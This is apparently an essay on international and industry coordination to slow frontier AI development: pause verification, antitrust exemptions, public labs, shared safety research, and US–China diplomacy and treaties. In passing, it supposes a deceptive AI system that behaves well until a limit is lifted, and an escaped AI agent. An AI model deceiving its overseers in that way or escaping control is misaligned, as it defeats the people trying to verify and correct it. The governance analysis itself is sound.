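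Each side has to detect cheating early enough to respond. In a hypothetical example, two countries freeze their AI research, and one would need 12 months of secret work to get past the frozen frontier. If the other takes four months to notice, it has eight months to protest, impose sanctions or restart its own programme. But computing power keeps growing during the freeze. Once a cheating country can work twice as fast, it needs only six months, and if detection still takes four, the other has two months to respond.

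*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries. It finds that cooperation can last only as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Deterrence gets harder as the time for a response shrinks. In one worked example, cooperation can last through month 18.9. That number depends on the example, but the existence of a limit is a reason to include new chips in an agreement or to plan for better monitoring over time.

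Negotiators would also have to decide when the limit should end. Without an end condition, opponents could fairly describe a temporary limit as a permanent ban. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers an absence of AI accidents as one possible condition, but accidents might be absent because the limit was working, and a deceptive system might behave well until the limit was lifted. Progress in safety research would be a more informative condition, though the signatories would have to agree on how to measure it.

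### When rivals agree to go slower

Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, because that raises prices for customers. An agreement among AI companies to delay better models could look much like a cartel. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", mentioned antitrust as one of the difficulties of a coordinated slowdown.

Regulators have good reason to be suspicious when competitors cooperate. In 1969 the US government accused the major American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment for cars. The companies settled without admitting guilt and promised not to do so. AI companies could likewise use a meeting about safety to agree on prices, divide up customers or put off expensive safeguards.

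American antitrust law leaves some room for developers to cooperate. Under Justice Department guidance that Gan cites, officials weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting instead of automatically treating them as illegal. Shared safety tests would fit this guidance fairly easily. An agreement on how fast to do research might not, so Congress could pass a narrow exemption that covered research speed and safety standards but not prices, customers or the amount of service sold. The Justice Department could approve the agreement's text, attend the developers' meetings and look for price rises that the safety measures didn't explain. The exemption could expire unless Congress renewed it.

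Such an agreement might not hurt customers at first. Labs could use the computing power they no longer used for research to serve customers, which might make existing models cheaper. But customers would wait longer for better ones. Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't show which effect would be larger.

An antitrust exemption makes an agreement legal, but xAI could still refuse to join and members could still break it. If the government imposed the limit, it would also bind the companies that didn't want to join, and it would avoid most of the antitrust problem because companies would be obeying the law instead of making a private agreement. The case for an exemption is strongest when Congress is too divided to pass a limit but can agree to let willing companies try one.

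### Fewer firms, a public project or shared findings

Governments could also change the market in which developers compete. Gan finds that more competitors mean more danger, as do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and this favours mergers. But in Polborn's earlier model the danger is greatest with two rivals, so a merger that reduced three labs to two could increase it.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources may make firms safer when there are few of them but add to the danger when there are many. A cap on computing power could therefore help when many firms are racing but do harm when few are, because each would have less computing power for safety research. This conclusion comes from one model. A regulator could guard against the harm by exempting safety research from the cap.

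The same economists find that a cautious public project can also help in some circumstances. A government laboratory doesn't need to satisfy investors. If it had a good chance of reaching the most powerful AI first, private firms would have less to gain by rushing, and if it won, it could wait until the system was safe. However, a public laboratory that was slower than the companies would have little effect on their race. A laboratory that officials judged by its speed would join the race itself, and it might take scarce safety researchers from the companies. China could see an American project as an attempt at military dominance and respond with its own. A project run jointly by several countries would reduce that fear but take longer to set up.

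Mergers and public projects both concentrate power. A single company with the only superintelligence could charge what it liked and dictate terms to governments. A government in the same position could spy on its opponents or make itself impossible to vote out. *Against racing to AGI* counts such misuse as a catastrophic risk even when the AI does exactly what its owner wants. A merger could therefore reduce the risk of losing control of AI while increasing the risk of tyranny. Outside auditors, divided control over major decisions and published rules on the system's use would lower the risk of tyranny, but they would have to be in place before anyone had such a system.

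A strict common limit raises some of the same worries, because the inspectors need access to every large data centre. Mowshowitz is impatient with people who call any preparation for a deal "international tyranny", and he is right that planning for a limit isn't tyranny. But the design of the inspectorate matters, because an agency that counts chips has far less power than one that reads every experiment.

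Gan proposes that every lab publish its capability findings immediately, which would spread power instead of concentrating it. No lab could then get ahead, so none could win the prize by moving faster. Each lab's research would also speed up everyone's progress equally, so each lab would bear the full danger that its work added. In the model, the labs would then slow to the same pace as under the best common limit, without anyone setting a speed.

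In practice, publication would fall short of this. A lab that published its findings after six months would keep a six-month lead. It could also hold back its best work, and an inspector would have trouble proving that an unpublished idea existed. Foreign rivals, terrorists and criminals could also read the published findings. According to Willison, Amodei warned in July that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than American companies. Anthropic would therefore be unlikely to publish everything it knew.

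Publishing safety findings is much easier to defend. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* argues that both countries should share research on alignment and control, because when one side keeps a safety technique secret, everyone is at greater risk from the other side's accidents. Sharing would not stop the race, but a country could benefit from it even if it got nothing in return.

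### Would China stop?

The usual objection to any American limit is that China would ignore it. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." At the same event he said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

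If only the United States slowed down, Chinese developers would probably catch up, and the world would still face their accidents. This objection is strong against a pause by one country but weaker against an agreement that would bind the United States only while inspectors could confirm that China was complying. Bessent assumes that China would refuse such a deal, which only negotiations could test.

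*Against racing to AGI* goes further and argues that racing isn't in a state's own interest. People who favour racing treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. With illustrative payoffs, two countries that hold back get 3 each and two that race get 2 each, but a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each therefore does better to race, whatever the other does. The paper replies that a lone racer would get much less than 4, because racing makes loss of control and war more likely, and because even the first country to build AGI might not be able to dominate the others. If racing alone is worth less than 3, each country does better to hold back as long as the other does.

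This doesn't fully answer Bessent. A country that holds back against a racer still gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get by racing, and the paper concedes that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. But it adds that the opponent's choice is uncertain and that each side can influence the other's. An American official who announces that China will never pause gives China a reason to expect America to race. The argument also depends on how dangerous leaders think AI is. A leader who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% may still consider racing alone the best outcome.

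A race to develop AI could lead to war even if AI stays under human control, and the country that wins the race could still end up worse off for having taken part. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country might attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, though they see reasons to doubt that nuclear powers would take that risk. A race could also make the existing dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because many advanced chips are made there.

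The United States might also lose its lead more slowly than Bessent fears. In Gan's model of a pause between countries, the follower advances partly by copying the leader. The closer it gets, the less it can copy, so a leader that pauses stays ahead longer than the size of its lead suggests. This strengthens the case for a short pause, but it doesn't protect a leader that waits indefinitely while its rival continues.

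### What China has said

China's leaders have repeatedly called for human control of AI but have not publicly promised to slow down. In July Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should share governance rules and technical standards. On 19 November he told President Trump in Shenzhen that China and the United States should coordinate against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, ed. Xiong, 2026).

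China Central Television, the state broadcaster, was more specific around the beginning of September. In a post that many observers read as China's terms for talks, it wanted the two countries to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". It also wanted the United States to first prove that any rules worked on American companies, and asked why the US government shouldn't subject companies like Anthropic to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models.

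The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, thinks the United States has mostly met that second condition, because it has restricted American models and state prosecutors are investigating OpenAI. That assessment is too generous, because the federal testing framework is secret and voluntary, and the audits that Illinois requires don't start until January 2028. A Chinese negotiator could fairly say that American companies still face few binding rules.

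China may have selfish reasons to want a limit. The Communist Party cares above all about staying in power, and a rogue American system could threaten its rule by causing chaos in China. But a country that is behind also gains when the leading country slows down, so Chinese calls for restraint could be sincere, tactical or both. Proposing mutual inspections would help to distinguish these motives, since a government that only wanted to slow its rival would be reluctant to open its own data centres.

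The talks have so far produced ways to communicate. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. In November Bessent described the channel as a way for the two governments to alert each other directly to serious incidents, and expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

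Bessent also said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi both wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Yet Trump said at the same summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of his meeting with Xi doesn't describe any specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

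An alert channel resembles the early-warning convention that governments adopted after Chernobyl. It could stop one country from mistaking an escaped agent for an attack by the other, which is especially important between nuclear powers. It would also give officials on both sides practice in sharing embarrassing facts, which they would need to do to verify a limit later.

### Treaties and declarations

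A treaty could make a common limit binding on many countries. It would have to define what it limited, probably chips or large training runs, and give an inspectorate the right to visit data centres. Even then, countries could refuse to join, cheat or withdraw. The Montreal Protocol addressed refusal to join by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell advanced chips to non-members. This would put heavy pressure on most countries, but less on China, which makes some of its own, and none on the United States if it stayed out and its suppliers kept selling to it. A useful treaty therefore needs both countries, although it could start with only those two.

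On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. None of these promises requires a company to delay training its next model. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

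On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. That would be faster than the Montreal Protocol, which took 28 months even with years of preparation and substitutes on the way. For AI, governments have no agreed way to measure the danger and no substitute to sell. Four days before Guterres's request, the president of the country with the leading developers had also told other leaders that he opposed global rules.
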